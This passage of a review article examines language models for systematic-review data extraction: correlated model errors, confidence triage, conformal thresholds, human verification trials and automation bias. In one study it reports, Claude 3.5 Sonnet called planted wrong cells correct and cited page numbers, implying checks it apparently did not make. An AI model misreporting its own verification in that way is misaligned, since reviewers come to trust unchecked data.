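The breakdown also shows that the two models' errors were far from independent. GPT-5.2 was wrong in 25 fields and Gemini in 21. If their errors had been unrelated, both would have been wrong in about 1.4 fields (25 × 21 / 384), but both were wrong in 15. The review *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* reports that an older pair, GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus, was 94% accurate where the two agreed. The newer pair was no better, at 92% where they agreed, though its fields were probably harder and the grading was strict.

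Models can make the same mistake partly because some fields are hard for any reader. In the orthopaedic papers, the models often confused the original operation with the repeat when assigning a surgical technique, and a confusing passage can mislead two models in the same way. Models may also receive the same faulty input, such as an ambiguous field definition or badly converted text. Sanlier and colleagues gave all four models text from one conversion program, so any conversion error would have reached all of them.

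Different models also often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both answered wrongly, they would have picked the same wrong option a third of the time by chance. They did so substantially more often, especially if they came from the same developer, and two related Llama models agreed 97% of the time. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, so replacing both models with better ones may reduce the number of errors but increase the proportion that comparing their answers can't reveal.

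Adding more models to a majority vote doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. These are legal exam questions, which are designed to include an attractive wrong option, so the effect is probably smaller in data extraction.

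For extraction, varying the input probably helps more than adding a third or fourth model. For example, one model could work from the parsed text and another from images of the pages, so that an exponent lost in parsing would show up as a disagreement. None of these studies tested that arrangement.

### The 804 entries of Ren and colleagues

*Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (Ren, Li and colleagues, July 2026) gives unusually detailed figures on what triage catches. Their software extracts survival and response results from cancer trials.

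In one test of single-pass extraction, Gemini 3.1 Pro extracted data from a paper on one lung cancer trial and got only 55.6% of the cells on overall survival right. In two subgroups, it swapped the median survival of the treated and control patients, which reverses the apparent result. Checking only that each number appears in the paper would not have caught either swap.

With the same model, the multi-agent system got the whole table right. It divides papers into short pieces of text, tables and figures, then gives the extraction agent only the pieces that match the treatment, subgroup and outcome of the cell it is filling. Each value goes through a fixed number of correction rounds. One trial is weak evidence, but restricting the agent to matching pieces is a sensible way to avoid mixing up groups.

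Each value then gets a confidence label:

- High: every round gives the same number, the source explicitly links it to the right patients, and the agent didn't have to calculate or infer anything.
- Medium: at least half of the rounds agree but not all, or all agree but linking the number to the right patients took some minor deduction.
- Low: most rounds give different results, or the data are missing, obscured by the layout or impossible to link to a patient group.

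The agent corrects its earlier answer instead of starting afresh, so some of the agreement between rounds may just be the model repeating itself.

The larger test covered 30 trials in three cancers and used three cheaper models together. One of the models belongs to HopeAI, which employs some of the researchers. Each entry consisted of an estimate and both ends of its confidence interval, and counted as right only if all three values exactly matched the paper.

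| Confidence label | Entries | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 741 | 670 | 71 |
| Medium | 29 | 12 | 17 |
| Low | 34 | 8 | 26 |
| All | 804 | 690 | 114 |

The labels help reviewers find errors, but most errors are in entries not labeled low or medium. Of the 63 entries with a low or medium label, 43 were wrong, whereas 63 entries picked at random would contain about nine errors. Those 43 were 38% of all 114 errors, so if reviewers corrected them and checked nothing else, 71 wrong entries would remain, or 8.8% of the table.

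Ren and colleagues therefore also flag a high-confidence entry if it comes from poor material, such as a low-resolution survival curve or a compressed supplementary file, or if it is unclear which version of a publication to use, for example when a first report and a later follow-up give different values. They attribute 50 of the 71 high-confidence errors to these source problems and the other 21 to the models.

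| What reviewers check and correct | Entries to check | Errors left | Share of all 804 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 114 | 14.2% |
| Low and medium labels | 63 | 71 | 8.8% |
| Low and medium labels, and source problems | at least 113 | 21 | 2.6% |

The last row is a best case, because it assumes that reviewers fix every error in the entries they check, which they often don't. The workload is also uncertain, because the paper doesn't report how many correct high-confidence entries came from problematic sources. If none did, reviewers would check 63 + 50 = 113 entries, or 14% of the table. If one in five of the 670 correct entries did, they would check another 134, for a total of 247, or 31%. Cancer papers often report subgroup results in plots, so many correct entries may well have come from problematic sources.

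It is also unclear whether the software would have raised all 50 flags by itself. The results table sorts errors by cause, and identifying the cause of a known error is easier than flagging a value before anyone knows it is wrong. A fair test would run the flagging step first, count every entry it flags, and only then compare the entries with the papers.

Despite these doubts, the case for flagging source problems is convincing, because a blurred figure can produce the same wrong reading in every round. *Beyond Logprobs* (2026) supports it with a different method, a classifier trained on agreement between model calls, the model's own uncertainty, document quality and the text's position on the page. The combined score reduced the error risk among accepted fields by 70% compared with the average probability of the model's output alone. Kotte combined only scores derived from the models' answers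 and gained almost nothing. Although the two studies used different data, their results suggest that a second signal is most useful when it adds information the first one lacks.

### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

A team still has to decide how high a score must be for a value to go unchecked. Conformal methods use data to set this threshold and provide a guarantee for it. The team first collects a calibration set, a sample of extracted values it knows the right answers for. Software then finds the lowest score above which the share of wrong values stays under a target, such as 10%. For new papers, the software accepts values above that score and sends the rest to a person.

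Shrestha and Kim (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, state the guarantee as follows, where α is the target:

expected value of (wrong accepted values / all accepted values) ≤ α

This holds only if the calibration values and the new values are exchangeable, meaning that any of the new values could equally well have been in the calibration set. A random sample of a project's own values roughly satisfies this condition. A threshold calibrated on recent papers with clear tables doesn't carry over to scanned papers from the 1980s. A new model or prompt also requires a new calibration.

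Shrestha and Kim extracted findings from 100 chest X-ray reports and compared them with physicians' annotations. With a target of 10%, the method sent 59.3% of GPT-4.1's values to a person, but 19.6% of Llama 4 Maverick's. The two models were about equally accurate, but Llama's confidence scores better separated right values from wrong ones. With a target of 5%, the method accepted no values from either model.

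On the half of the data kept for testing, 12.4% of GPT-4.1's accepted values and 13.0% of Llama's were wrong, so both missed the 10% target. One likely reason is that the procedure sets the threshold where the calibration set just meets the target, which leaves no margin for chance variation. Values from the same report also tend to be wrong together, so the sample contains less information than the same number of independent values would.

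The second dataset, drug labels, shows the danger of using one threshold for every section. Overall, only 2.3% of the values were wrong according to a model that checked them, so with a 5% error target the software could accept them all. But in the section on use in children, about a quarter were wrong. With a separate threshold for each section, the software sent that entire section to a person.

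Kotte uses a stricter guarantee: with at least 90% probability, the error rate among accepted values stays below the target. The simplest version adds a safety margin to the error rate observed in the calibration set:

margin = √(ln(2/0.1) / 2n)

Here n is the number of calibration values above the threshold. With 100 such values the margin is 12 percentage points, and with 600 it is still 5. If every value is either right or wrong, an exact calculation needs far fewer values. For a threshold fixed in advance, 45 independent values with no errors are enough to support a 5% target with 90% confidence.

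The guarantee in Shrestha and Kim's form holds on average over many possible calibration sets, so any one small set can still give a threshold that is much too lenient. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that guarantees that hold for a calibration set of any size may encourage inexperienced clinicians to use sets that are too small.

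Kotte also calculates how many values a person must check even if the signal is perfect. If the pipeline's error rate μ is above the target α, the team has to withhold at least this share:

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

In Ren and colleagues' data, the error rate μ is 14.2%. Meeting a 5% target would require withholding at least (0.142 − 0.05) / 0.95 = 9.7% of the entries, or 78 of 804, and that would be enough only if all 78 were wrong. Using their confidence labels to decide what to withhold removes 63 entries and leaves 9.6% of the accepted entries wrong. Adding the source flags would reduce that to about 3% or 4%, depending on how many correct entries are also withheld. A team can do this calculation after its baseline test to see whether a target is realistic.

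The guarantee held up well in Kotte's experiments when calibration and test data came from the same dataset. When the method calibrated on one dataset and accepted answers from another, it missed its target in 14 of 16 cases. An alternative that kept monitoring errors met the target in all 16, but it needed the right answer for every item, including the withheld ones, which a team that needs triage wouldn't have.

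None of these thresholds covers a row that the pipeline never returned, because a missing row has no score. Empty fields can also go unchecked. Under Ren and colleagues' rules, a field gets a high-confidence label if every round returns "not reported", even if the agent overlooked the value each time. In the tests by Li and colleagues, most errors were missing fields. A calibration set should therefore include empty fields, with a separate threshold for them, and someone has to search the papers for values that the pipeline did not find.

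## What human checking adds to accuracy and what it costs in time

How much human checking improves accuracy depends on whether a person or a model extracted the values first, and on whether the checker could see those values. In the largest study so far, people who verified a model's extractions produced data with slightly fewer errors than two people working without a model, and took a median of 41 minutes less per paper. It is much less certain whether human checking improves on a good model working alone, because few extraction studies have measured this.

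### Three ways to divide the work

In most studies, a model extracts the data and a person verifies them. Suppose a pipeline returns five of the six rows from the invented membrane paper, omitting M2 at 500 hours, and lists M1's conductivity at 250 hours as 90.5 instead of 81. A verifier can catch the wrong conductivity by checking the plot, but the missing row is harder to catch because the table has no cell to compare with the paper.

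A team can also have a person extract the data and a model check it. The model can catch slips that tired people make, such as a mistyped digit or swapped group sizes, if it compares every value with the paper. But it may overlook missing rows for the same reason a human verifier does.

In independent extraction, a model replaces one of the two people in double extraction. The missing row is now easy to spot because the person's table has a sixth row that the model's table lacks. An error stays hidden only if the person and the model both make it. This arrangement takes the most human time of the three if a model would otherwise do the first extraction, because a person still has to read every paper and fill in every field.

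### Gartlehner and colleagues' study within reviews

Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, tested human verification in six ongoing systematic reviews, with 63 studies and 9,341 data elements. Two teams extracted the same data in parallel. Gartlehner's slides on the design describe a human-only team, in which one investigator extracted the data and another validated them, and an AI-assisted team, in which people wrote the prompts, a version of Claude extracted the data, and a person validated them. Independent adjudicators, who didn't know which team had produced which answer, compared the two sets and resolved the discrepancies.

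| Measure (95% confidence interval) | Claude plus a human verifier | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% (90.4–91.6) | 89.0% (88.3–89.6) |
| Recall | 89.4% (88.6–90.1) | 86.5% (85.7–87.3) |
| Precision | 99.2% (99.0–99.4) | 98.9% (98.6–99.1) |
| Major errors | 2.5% (2.2–2.8) | 2.7% (2.4–3.1) |

The difference in accuracy is about 187 elements, or three per study. The difference in major errors is only about 19 elements, and the confidence intervals overlap, so the study doesn't show that the model reduced major errors. The intervals are also probably too narrow, because the 9,341 elements come from only 63 studies. A cautious reading is that the two methods were about equally accurate and the method that used the model was faster.

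Omissions were the most common error in both teams, which is why recall is about ten points below precision. Whether a model or a colleague filled in the table, people checking it apparently correct wrong entries more reliably than they notice missing ones.

The teams' final answers differed on 22.8% of the elements, but their error rates, 9.0% and 11.0%, add up to only 20.0%. So on at least 2.8% of the elements, the answers differed and neither was counted as wrong, presumably because they differed in wording or detail. Gartlehner and colleagues acknowledge that judging agreement and classifying errors were partly subjective. If the adjudicators examined only the discrepancies, as the slides suggest, both teams' true error rates would be higher, because the adjudicators would have missed errors that the teams shared.

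The study has no group in which Claude's answers went unverified, so it can't show how many errors the verifiers removed or whether they introduced new ones.

The models were Claude 2.1, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released between November 2023 and June 2024. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) is a June 2026 protocol, with no results yet, for a similar comparison using the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 (released in February 2026). In one team, a person will extract data from 100 randomised trials in child health and another person will verify it. In the other, Claude will extract the data and a person will verify it. This gives 4,400 data elements after allowing for fields that depend on each other.

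Two smaller tests in the protocol may be more informative than the main comparison. For 25 of the trials, the researchers will repeat Claude's extraction after a week and after a month to see whether the answers change. They will also give Claude a mix of its own right and wrong answers to check against the papers, which would show whether a model can replace the human verifier. In the main comparison, the adjudicator will examine only elements on which the teams disagree, and so will miss any errors the teams share.

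### Randomised trials

Random assignment helps rule out the possibility that one group had better extractors or easier papers, but the completed trials are small. In *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews* (Ishikane, Kataoka and colleagues, 2026), five infectious disease specialists in Japan completed 20 tasks on papers about mpox. They took a mean of 27.5 minutes with a summary written by OpenAI's o3 and 34.5 minutes without one. After adjustment for differences between people and papers, the saving was 7.9 minutes, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −1.5 to 17.3, so the summaries may have saved no time.

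Accuracy was 100% in both groups, but the trial was a weak test of accuracy. One expert judged whether each summary conveyed the article's intended meaning, which is easier to get right than a table of event counts. The model received only the first 10,000 characters of each paper, probably less than half of an average one, so it had no access to numbers in later results tables. The specialists were native Japanese speakers reading English papers, so some of the time saved may have come from having a summary in Japanese.

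*A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* reports a pilot with LEADS, a language model for medical literature. Two medical researchers each had 360 extraction tasks across 90 clinical trial publications, and a randomly chosen half of the tasks came with LEADS's answers. Accuracy was 0.85 with the model's answers and 0.80 without, and the average time per task fell from 113.9 to 83.3 seconds. The researchers said the answers contained mistakes but helped them find the right place in the paper. With only two participants, their individual habits could explain much of the result. *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models* describes an even smaller comparison, in which two people each extracted data from five studies by hand and verified a model's output for five others.

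Neither Ishikane and colleagues nor the LEADS pilot compared a person working with a model to two people working independently, which many reviewers regard as the standard method. *Comparing the accuracy of AI-assisted data extraction versus human double extraction* (Peng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) is a protocol for a randomised trial that will make this comparison. One group will verify what an AI tool has extracted, and the other will do human double extraction. Participants will extract event counts and group sizes, as in the student trial by Zhu and colleagues, and the data will come from ten trials in sleep medicine. The team planned to publish in 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December.

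Cochrane is preparing a broader test, an adaptive platform study within reviews that will assess screening, data extraction and judgements about bias (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026, *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods*). Platform studies can usually add new methods while they run. That would help because, in nearly all of this research, the models are obsolete by the time the results come out.

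### When a model checks a person's work

A model's approval of human-extracted data can be very weak evidence that the data are correct. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review*, Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a table that a person had extracted from ten documents on health and urban planning. They had planted 39 errors in the table, including wrong dates, swapped columns, swapped rows and random sentences, and Claude found 2 of them.

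The model caught one of ten wrong publication dates and one of four random sentences, but none of the swaps. For many of the wrong cells, it reported that the extraction was correct and cited a page number. A reviewer seeing those page numbers would naturally assume that the model had compared the cells with the pages.

The model's suggestions on the original table, which had no planted errors, were also mostly unhelpful. Four of its 15 proposed corrections to citation details had potential value, as did 8 of its 38 proposed additions to the findings. Many of the rest duplicated what was already there, and four additions didn't come from the document in question. Someone had to read all 53 suggestions to find the 12 with potential value.

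The test was hard partly because Claude had to check five documents at once, with the review's protocol and instructions in the same prompt. A newer model that checked one value at a time would probably do much better. Still, a team that wants to use a model as a checker can easily run the same test by planting a few dozen errors in a copy of its table and counting how many the model reports.

In *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier*, Manso, Fu and Thompson (2026) built a dataset of 2,507 comparisons between AI and older methods of scientific analysis. People first found and extracted every comparison. GPT-4 then located the evidence in each paper, checked the numbers against it and reported whether it agreed with the human entry, and a person settled any disagreement. They had people go first to avoid automation bias, since people who haven't seen a model's answer can't be swayed by it. In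 describing the procedure, they don't say how many errors GPT-4 found, so it's unclear how much its check improved the data.

In the review *Acceptance and Commitment Therapy for Children, Adolescents, and Young Adults With Cancer*, two people independently finished extracting the data before they consulted Claude Sonnet 4.5, which cross-checked the results. This approach makes sense for a small review with high stakes, but it saves no time because the model's check is added to a full double extraction.

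### Independent extraction by a person and a model

A model can help check a person's answers without seeing them. It can extract the same data independently, and software can then compare the two tables. This prevents the model from approving a person's wrong answer by mistake.

Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, tested whether Elicit, a commercial research assistant, and ChatGPT with GPT-4o were good enough for this role. In July 2024, they used each tool to make 90 extractions from 30 articles taken from three published reviews, and compared the results with the original reviewers' data. The F1 score was 92% for Elicit and 90% for ChatGPT.

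The scoring was lenient. An extraction that lacked one data point still counted as correct, and the researchers didn't penalize the tools for omitting data that people had read from graphs. Under this scoring, Elicit returned everything relevant in 80 of 90 extractions (89%) and ChatGPT in 76 (84%). For the outcome that each review was about, the most important item for a meta-analysis, Elicit did so in 22 of 30 extractions and ChatGPT in 21.

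ChatGPT and Elicit rarely made the same mistake. At least one of them fell short on 20 of the 90 extractions, and both fell short on 4, compared with the one to two expected if their errors were unrelated. But only one of the four shared failures was identical, so comparing the two outputs would have revealed a discrepancy in 19 of the 20 cases. ChatGPT's errors came mostly from running text and Elicit's mostly from tables, which suggests that the tools process papers differently. This result is more encouraging than the overlap between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro in the test by Vivekanantha and colleagues, although both samples are small.

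Helms Andersen and colleagues propose that an AI tool replace the second human extractor, who would instead reconcile differences between the tool's extractions and the first person's. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. Their reference standard was the finished work of two people, so the data can't show how often one person and a tool would have made the same error.

Jensen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about ChatGPT-4o. They had decided in advance that a tool would qualify as a second reviewer if at least 80% of its answers were correct and fewer than 10% were false. ChatGPT-4o's answers were 92.4% correct and 5.2% false, and the remaining 2.4% lacked some or all of the information. When the researchers repeated the extraction from another account, the ratings of the answers agreed 98.2% of the time for items that the source paper reported, but 77.2% for items that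 it didn't. A second run could therefore help expose invented values.

How much a person gains from such a comparison depends on how often the person, rather than the AI, is wrong. In *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, Sercombe, Bryant and Wilson (2025) compared human extractors with a custom GPT they had built (a version of ChatGPT with stored instructions) on ten studies from each of two reviews. Agreement was 91.45% in a review of methods for tracking substance use and 89.31% in a review of wellbeing programmes, but only 77.50% for statistical results.

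These rates imply roughly 37 disagreements in each review. The GPT was right and the person wrong on 14 fields in the substance use review (nearly four in ten disagreements), but on only 4 in the wellbeing review (about one in ten). Someone who settled every disagreement in the person's favour would have kept all 18 errors. The GPT's most common mistake was to report "not specified" for information that the paper contained. Such disagreements are easy to settle when a person has already found the value.

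The reviewer's and the model's extractions also have to stay independent. Macnamara (2026), in a commentary on AI in meta-analyses, warns that iterative prompts might reduce coding independence. If a reviewer extracts ten papers and then rewrites the prompt until the model gives the same answers, the model may repeat the reviewer's misreading of a definition, and their agreement on those papers is no longer evidence that the values are right.

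### Better than people, better than the model, or better than both

Papers often describe a collaboration between people and AI as successful without making clear what it was better than. Three comparisons are possible, and they can give different answers:

- Against people alone. This matters to a team that now extracts by hand and is considering a model.
- Against the model alone. This matters to a team that has a pipeline and wants to know whether human checking is worth paying for.
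- Against whichever of the two is better. This shows whether the combination achieves something that neither does alone.

*SciDaSynth* (2024) is one of the few extraction studies that allow comparisons between people using an AI tool, people working by hand and the AI alone. Its tool builds a table from papers, highlights empty or doubtful cells and links each row to its source. Twelve nutrition researchers used it to extract four fields from ten papers on vitamins and minerals in crops. They extracted the same fields by hand from another ten papers, using a PDF viewer that displayed the text, tables and figures. The tool's underlying GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 pipeline was also run four times without human correction. The lead author of the review that supplied the papers scored every table without knowing how it had been made.

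People using the tool scored 16.73 out of 20, much higher than the pipeline alone, which scored 13.00. People working by hand scored 16.18. The 0.55-point difference between the two groups of people could easily be chance (p = 0.56), so the study gives no evidence that the tool made people more accurate. The tool did save time, cutting the work on ten papers from 43.6 minutes to 31.5.

Many of the pipeline's errors came from a lack of context. For the field "raw nutrient value", it didn't treat "unprocessed" or a processing time of zero as raw. Nutrition researchers know that both mean raw, so their checking improved accuracy a good deal. A more explicit field definition might have prevented some of these errors without any checking.

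The broadest evidence on whether people working with AI outperform the better of the two working alone comes from outside data extraction. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.23). Both results can hold because an AI system can help a person who would have done even better by leaving the task to it.

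People and AI together did better than either alone when people were the more accurate of the two (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (g = −0.54). In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Their explanation is that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to overrule the AI.

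Simple arithmetic leads to the same pattern. Suppose a pipeline extracts 1,000 values and gets 200 wrong. A reviewer corrects 60% of the wrong values and mistakenly changes 2% of the right ones (these rates are invented). The reviewer removes 120 errors and adds 16, so 96 remain. If a better pipeline gets only 20 wrong, the same reviewer removes 12 and adds about 20, so about 28 remain, which is more than before the review. Verification improves the table only if

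e × c > (1 − e) × s

where e is the pipeline's error rate, c is the share of wrong values that the reviewer corrects, and s is the share of right values that the reviewer spoils.

Extraction may be moving from tasks where people are better to tasks where the model is better. People beat the pipeline by about 16 percentage points in the SciDaSynth test, but the model beat graduate-level extractors by 13 points in the otto-SR test. Human checking may therefore come to add less accuracy than it did in studies of models from 2023 and 2024, and a careless reviewer could make a very accurate table worse.

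But a reviewer who doubts an extracted value, such as a conductivity, can check it against the paper. Participants in most of these experiments could not look up the answer, for example when judging whether a hotel review was fake. Access to the paper should keep the share of spoiled values low, at least for explicit fields. For fields that require interpretation, the paper may not settle the answer, so the warning from the meta-analysis is more relevant.

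Later papers dispute how general the result is. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that the pessimistic conclusion comes from paying too little attention to human learning. This objection seems fair for extraction, where a reviewer may work with the same pipeline for weeks, long enough to learn which fields it gets wrong.

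*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that AI agents update as new studies appear, found the same pattern with generative AI in an almost entirely different set of studies. Human-AI combinations again beat people alone but fell short of whichever of the two did better alone. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports an exception in question answering. People working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone, although people alone answered only 55.5% of the questions correctly. They improved even on questions the AI couldn't solve alone, which the paper attributes to active questioning and error-checking. The title of *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026) states its finding on a task closer to extraction, checking whether published social science results can be reproduced.

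Vaccaro and colleagues suggest giving people and AI only the parts of a task that each does better. Only three of the experiments they analyzed had tried this, with a positive but statistically uncertain result (g = 0.22). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which is also how verification normally works. In extraction, dividing the work by strength would mean accepting the model's answers for fields where it beats people in the baseline test and having people extract the rest.

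### Measured time savings

The table puts the results side by side. The rows for Vaccaro and colleagues cover other tasks and give Hedges' g instead of accuracy.

| Source | What was tested | Compared with | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartlehner and colleagues | model, then human verifier | two people, one verifying | 91.0% against 89.0% | median of 41 minutes less per paper |
| Ishikane and colleagues | person with a model's summary | one person | 100% in both | 27.5 against 34.5 minutes per paper |
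| *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* | expert with a model's answers | one expert | 0.85 against 0.80 | 83.3 against 113.9 seconds per task |
| Sercombe and colleagues | custom GPT, then human review | one person | about 90% agreement before review | under 14 against 36 minutes per paper |
| *SciDaSynth* | person with the tool | one person | 83.7% against 80.9% | 31.5 against 43.6 minutes for ten papers |
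| *SciDaSynth* | person with the tool | model alone | 83.7% against 65.0% | not reported |
| Helms Andersen and colleagues | model alone | two people, taken as correct | F1 of 92% (Elicit) and 90% (ChatGPT) | not reported |
| Jensen and colleagues | model alone | two people, taken as correct | 92.4% | 3.5 against 25–30 hours for 11 papers |
| Stewart-Evans and colleagues | model checking a person's table | planted errors | 2 of 39 found | not reported |
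| Vaccaro and colleagues | people with AI | people alone | g = 0.64 | not covered |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | people with AI | the better of the two | g = −0.23 | not covered |

Every study that timed the work found an average time saving, but the studies timed different tasks. The 3.5 hours in the ChatGPT-4o study cover pasting in the prompts and copying out the answers, but not checking the answers against the papers. The custom GPT took 26.6 seconds per paper, and a person then needed 13 minutes to review its output, so a faster model would save almost no more time.

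The custom GPT saved 22 minutes per paper compared with one person extracting alone. At that person's speed, two people extracting independently would need about 72 minutes per paper, plus time to settle disagreements. Replacing one of them with the GPT would reduce the extraction time to about 36 minutes of human work, still nearly three times the under 14 minutes a person takes to review the GPT's extraction. Sercombe and colleagues didn't measure how accurate the output was after that review, so it's unknown how much accuracy the extra work would add.

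More recent reports also find time savings. *Validation of Data Extraction by an Agentic AI Literature Review Platform*, a November 2026 conference abstract, reports 5 hours with the platform, compared with 19 for an epidemiologist. *Human versus artificial intelligence for data extraction in systematic literature reviews* searched in May 2026 for studies published since January 2025 and found consistent gains in efficiency, but only 7 of 537 records met its criteria. Gartlehner and colleagues list the difficulty of tracking time consistently as a limitation of their study.

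Using a model saves time overall only if the total time saved across the papers exceeds the set-up time. Sercombe and colleagues went through five versions of their instructions, and Stewart-Evans and colleagues found that preparing detailed instructions took a lot of time without improving the results enough. If a team spends 20 hours on the schema, prompts and pilot, it recovers that time after about 30 papers at a saving of 41 minutes per paper, about 55 papers at 22 minutes, or about 150 papers at the 7.9 minutes that Ishikane and colleagues measured. For a review of a dozen papers with a new schema, extracting by hand may well be quicker, although the team could still run a model afterwards as an independent second extractor.

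## Why reviewers accept wrong values and how to arrange the review

Checking a model's values usually takes less time than extracting them from scratch, but reviewers miss many errors. In the largest experiment covered here, they caught most misspelt numbers but fewer than a third of the errors they could spot only by applying a definition. Some simple changes probably help, such as showing reviewers the source passage instead of a model's argument for the value, and letting them flag an error with one click. There is much less evidence that bonus payments and compulsory approval buttons help.

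### Automation bias and its two errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Gupta (2020) connects it with two kinds of error in *Research summary*, a digest of a study on risk scores in child welfare. An error of commission means acting on wrong output. In the membrane example, a reviewer approves a conductivity of 90.5 although the plot shows 81. An error of omission means missing something because the machine did not point it out. In the same example, the pipeline leaves out M2 at 500 hours, and the reviewer approves the paper as complete. Triage flags can also cause omissions if a reviewer checks only the two flagged values in a paper and assumes that the other four are correct.

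Careful people also make these errors, for at least three reasons. The first is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. If the axis label is blurred and the screen already shows 90.5, a reading of about 90 seems natural. The second is effort. Accepting a value takes a click, while rejecting it may mean finding the figure, reading the marker and typing a new number. The third is that the machine is mostly right. If 95 of every 100 values are correct, a reviewer may check dozens in a row without finding an error, and the next check seems pointless.

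Two rates describe how well a reviewer copes with this:

undercorrection = wrong values accepted / all wrong values shown

overcorrection = right values rejected / all right values shown

When most values are right, overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether a reviewer catches errors, so a team should measure undercorrection separately. Suppose a reviewer sees 200 values, of which 20 are wrong, and accepts 8 of the wrong ones and rejects 9 of the right ones. Undercorrection is 8/20 = 40% and overcorrection is 9/180 = 5%. The reviewer has judged 183 of the 200 values correctly, or 91.5%, but would have scored 90% by accepting everything without looking.

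### An experiment with emissions data

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) tested 2,784 people on a task very similar to checking a data table. Each person saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports and judged whether a statement above each table was correct. One such statement was "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", where Scope 3 means indirect emissions other than those from purchased electricity. Although the statements credited an AI, the researchers wrote the values themselves and modelled the wrong ones on errors that language models had made on similar tables.

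| Error in the emissions value | Similar error in the membrane data | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelt or invented number | 18 instead of 81 | 82% |
| Right number from the wrong year or scope | the 500-hour value in the 250-hour row | about 77% |
| Number that breaks the definition | a conductivity that the paper only cites from earlier work | 31% |

Every screen showed the rules for a valid emissions value at the bottom, so showing reviewers the coding rules evidently isn't enough to stop them from accepting wrong values. The percentages are less certain than the large sample suggests, because nobody saw more than seven wrong values and each rate therefore depends on very few tables.

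Automation bias also can't explain all the missed errors. For one table, from BlackBerry, the value was correct, but recognising this required knowing the difference between two ways of calculating Scope 2 emissions. Only 21% of people judged it correctly, and most rejected it. They disagreed with the machine because they didn't understand the rule well enough to judge, and many who accepted values that broke a definition probably didn't understand the rule either. Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so they can't say how many errors the suggestions caused.

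The experiment varied three conditions, the first being whether people who flagged an error also had to type in the right value. *Bias in the Loop*, in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, reports in its abstract that this requirement led to fewer corrections and more accepted errors. The 2025 preprint adds that people also rejected fewer right values, so accuracy was no lower (68% with the requirement and 66% without). A regression that controlled for people's characteristics found no difference in accuracy. The preprint's abstract mentions only the harmful effects.

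Accepting a wrong value does more harm to a dataset than rejecting a right one, because rejected values get a second look, whereas accepted values go into the table. Beck and colleagues suggest that one group judge the values and another correct the flagged ones, so that reviewers don't make extra work for themselves by flagging errors.

The second condition, whether the first three values were all right or all wrong, made no meaningful difference to how people judged the remaining seven. A team apparently can't count on three errors at the start to make reviewers more careful. The third condition was a bonus of £0.75, on top of a payment of £1.95, for the most accurate 10% of participants. It didn't improve accuracy, perhaps because it was small and most people had little chance of winning it.

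People's attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with less favourable views accepted fewer wrong values and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct ones. This correlation doesn't show that making people more sceptical would help. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance*, a preprint by Puppart and Aru listed in the online module *The harsh verdict gets a pass*, suggests that brief training may not be enough.

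Beck and colleagues point out that AI researchers tend to like AI and may therefore miss errors when they evaluate AI systems themselves. Someone who has spent months building an extraction pipeline is probably not the best choice for its only reviewer.

### How far crowdworkers stand in for experts

The participants were crowdworkers, people who do short paid tasks online. Most would not have known the accounting rules behind the emissions figures, whereas an electrochemist who checks membrane data knows what counts as a new measurement. Experts would probably catch far more than 31% of definition errors, but the rate may be similarly low for teams that give the checking to students or assistants from another field.

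The effect of extra typing probably carries over better, because experts don't enjoy typing either. Expertise doesn't remove the problem. In one study that Mathes and colleagues reviewed, experienced reviewers made about as many extraction errors as inexperienced ones. *The harsh verdict gets a pass* reports a preregistered experiment from June 2026 that tested whether teachers corrected wrong grades from an AI and found that they had a blind spot.

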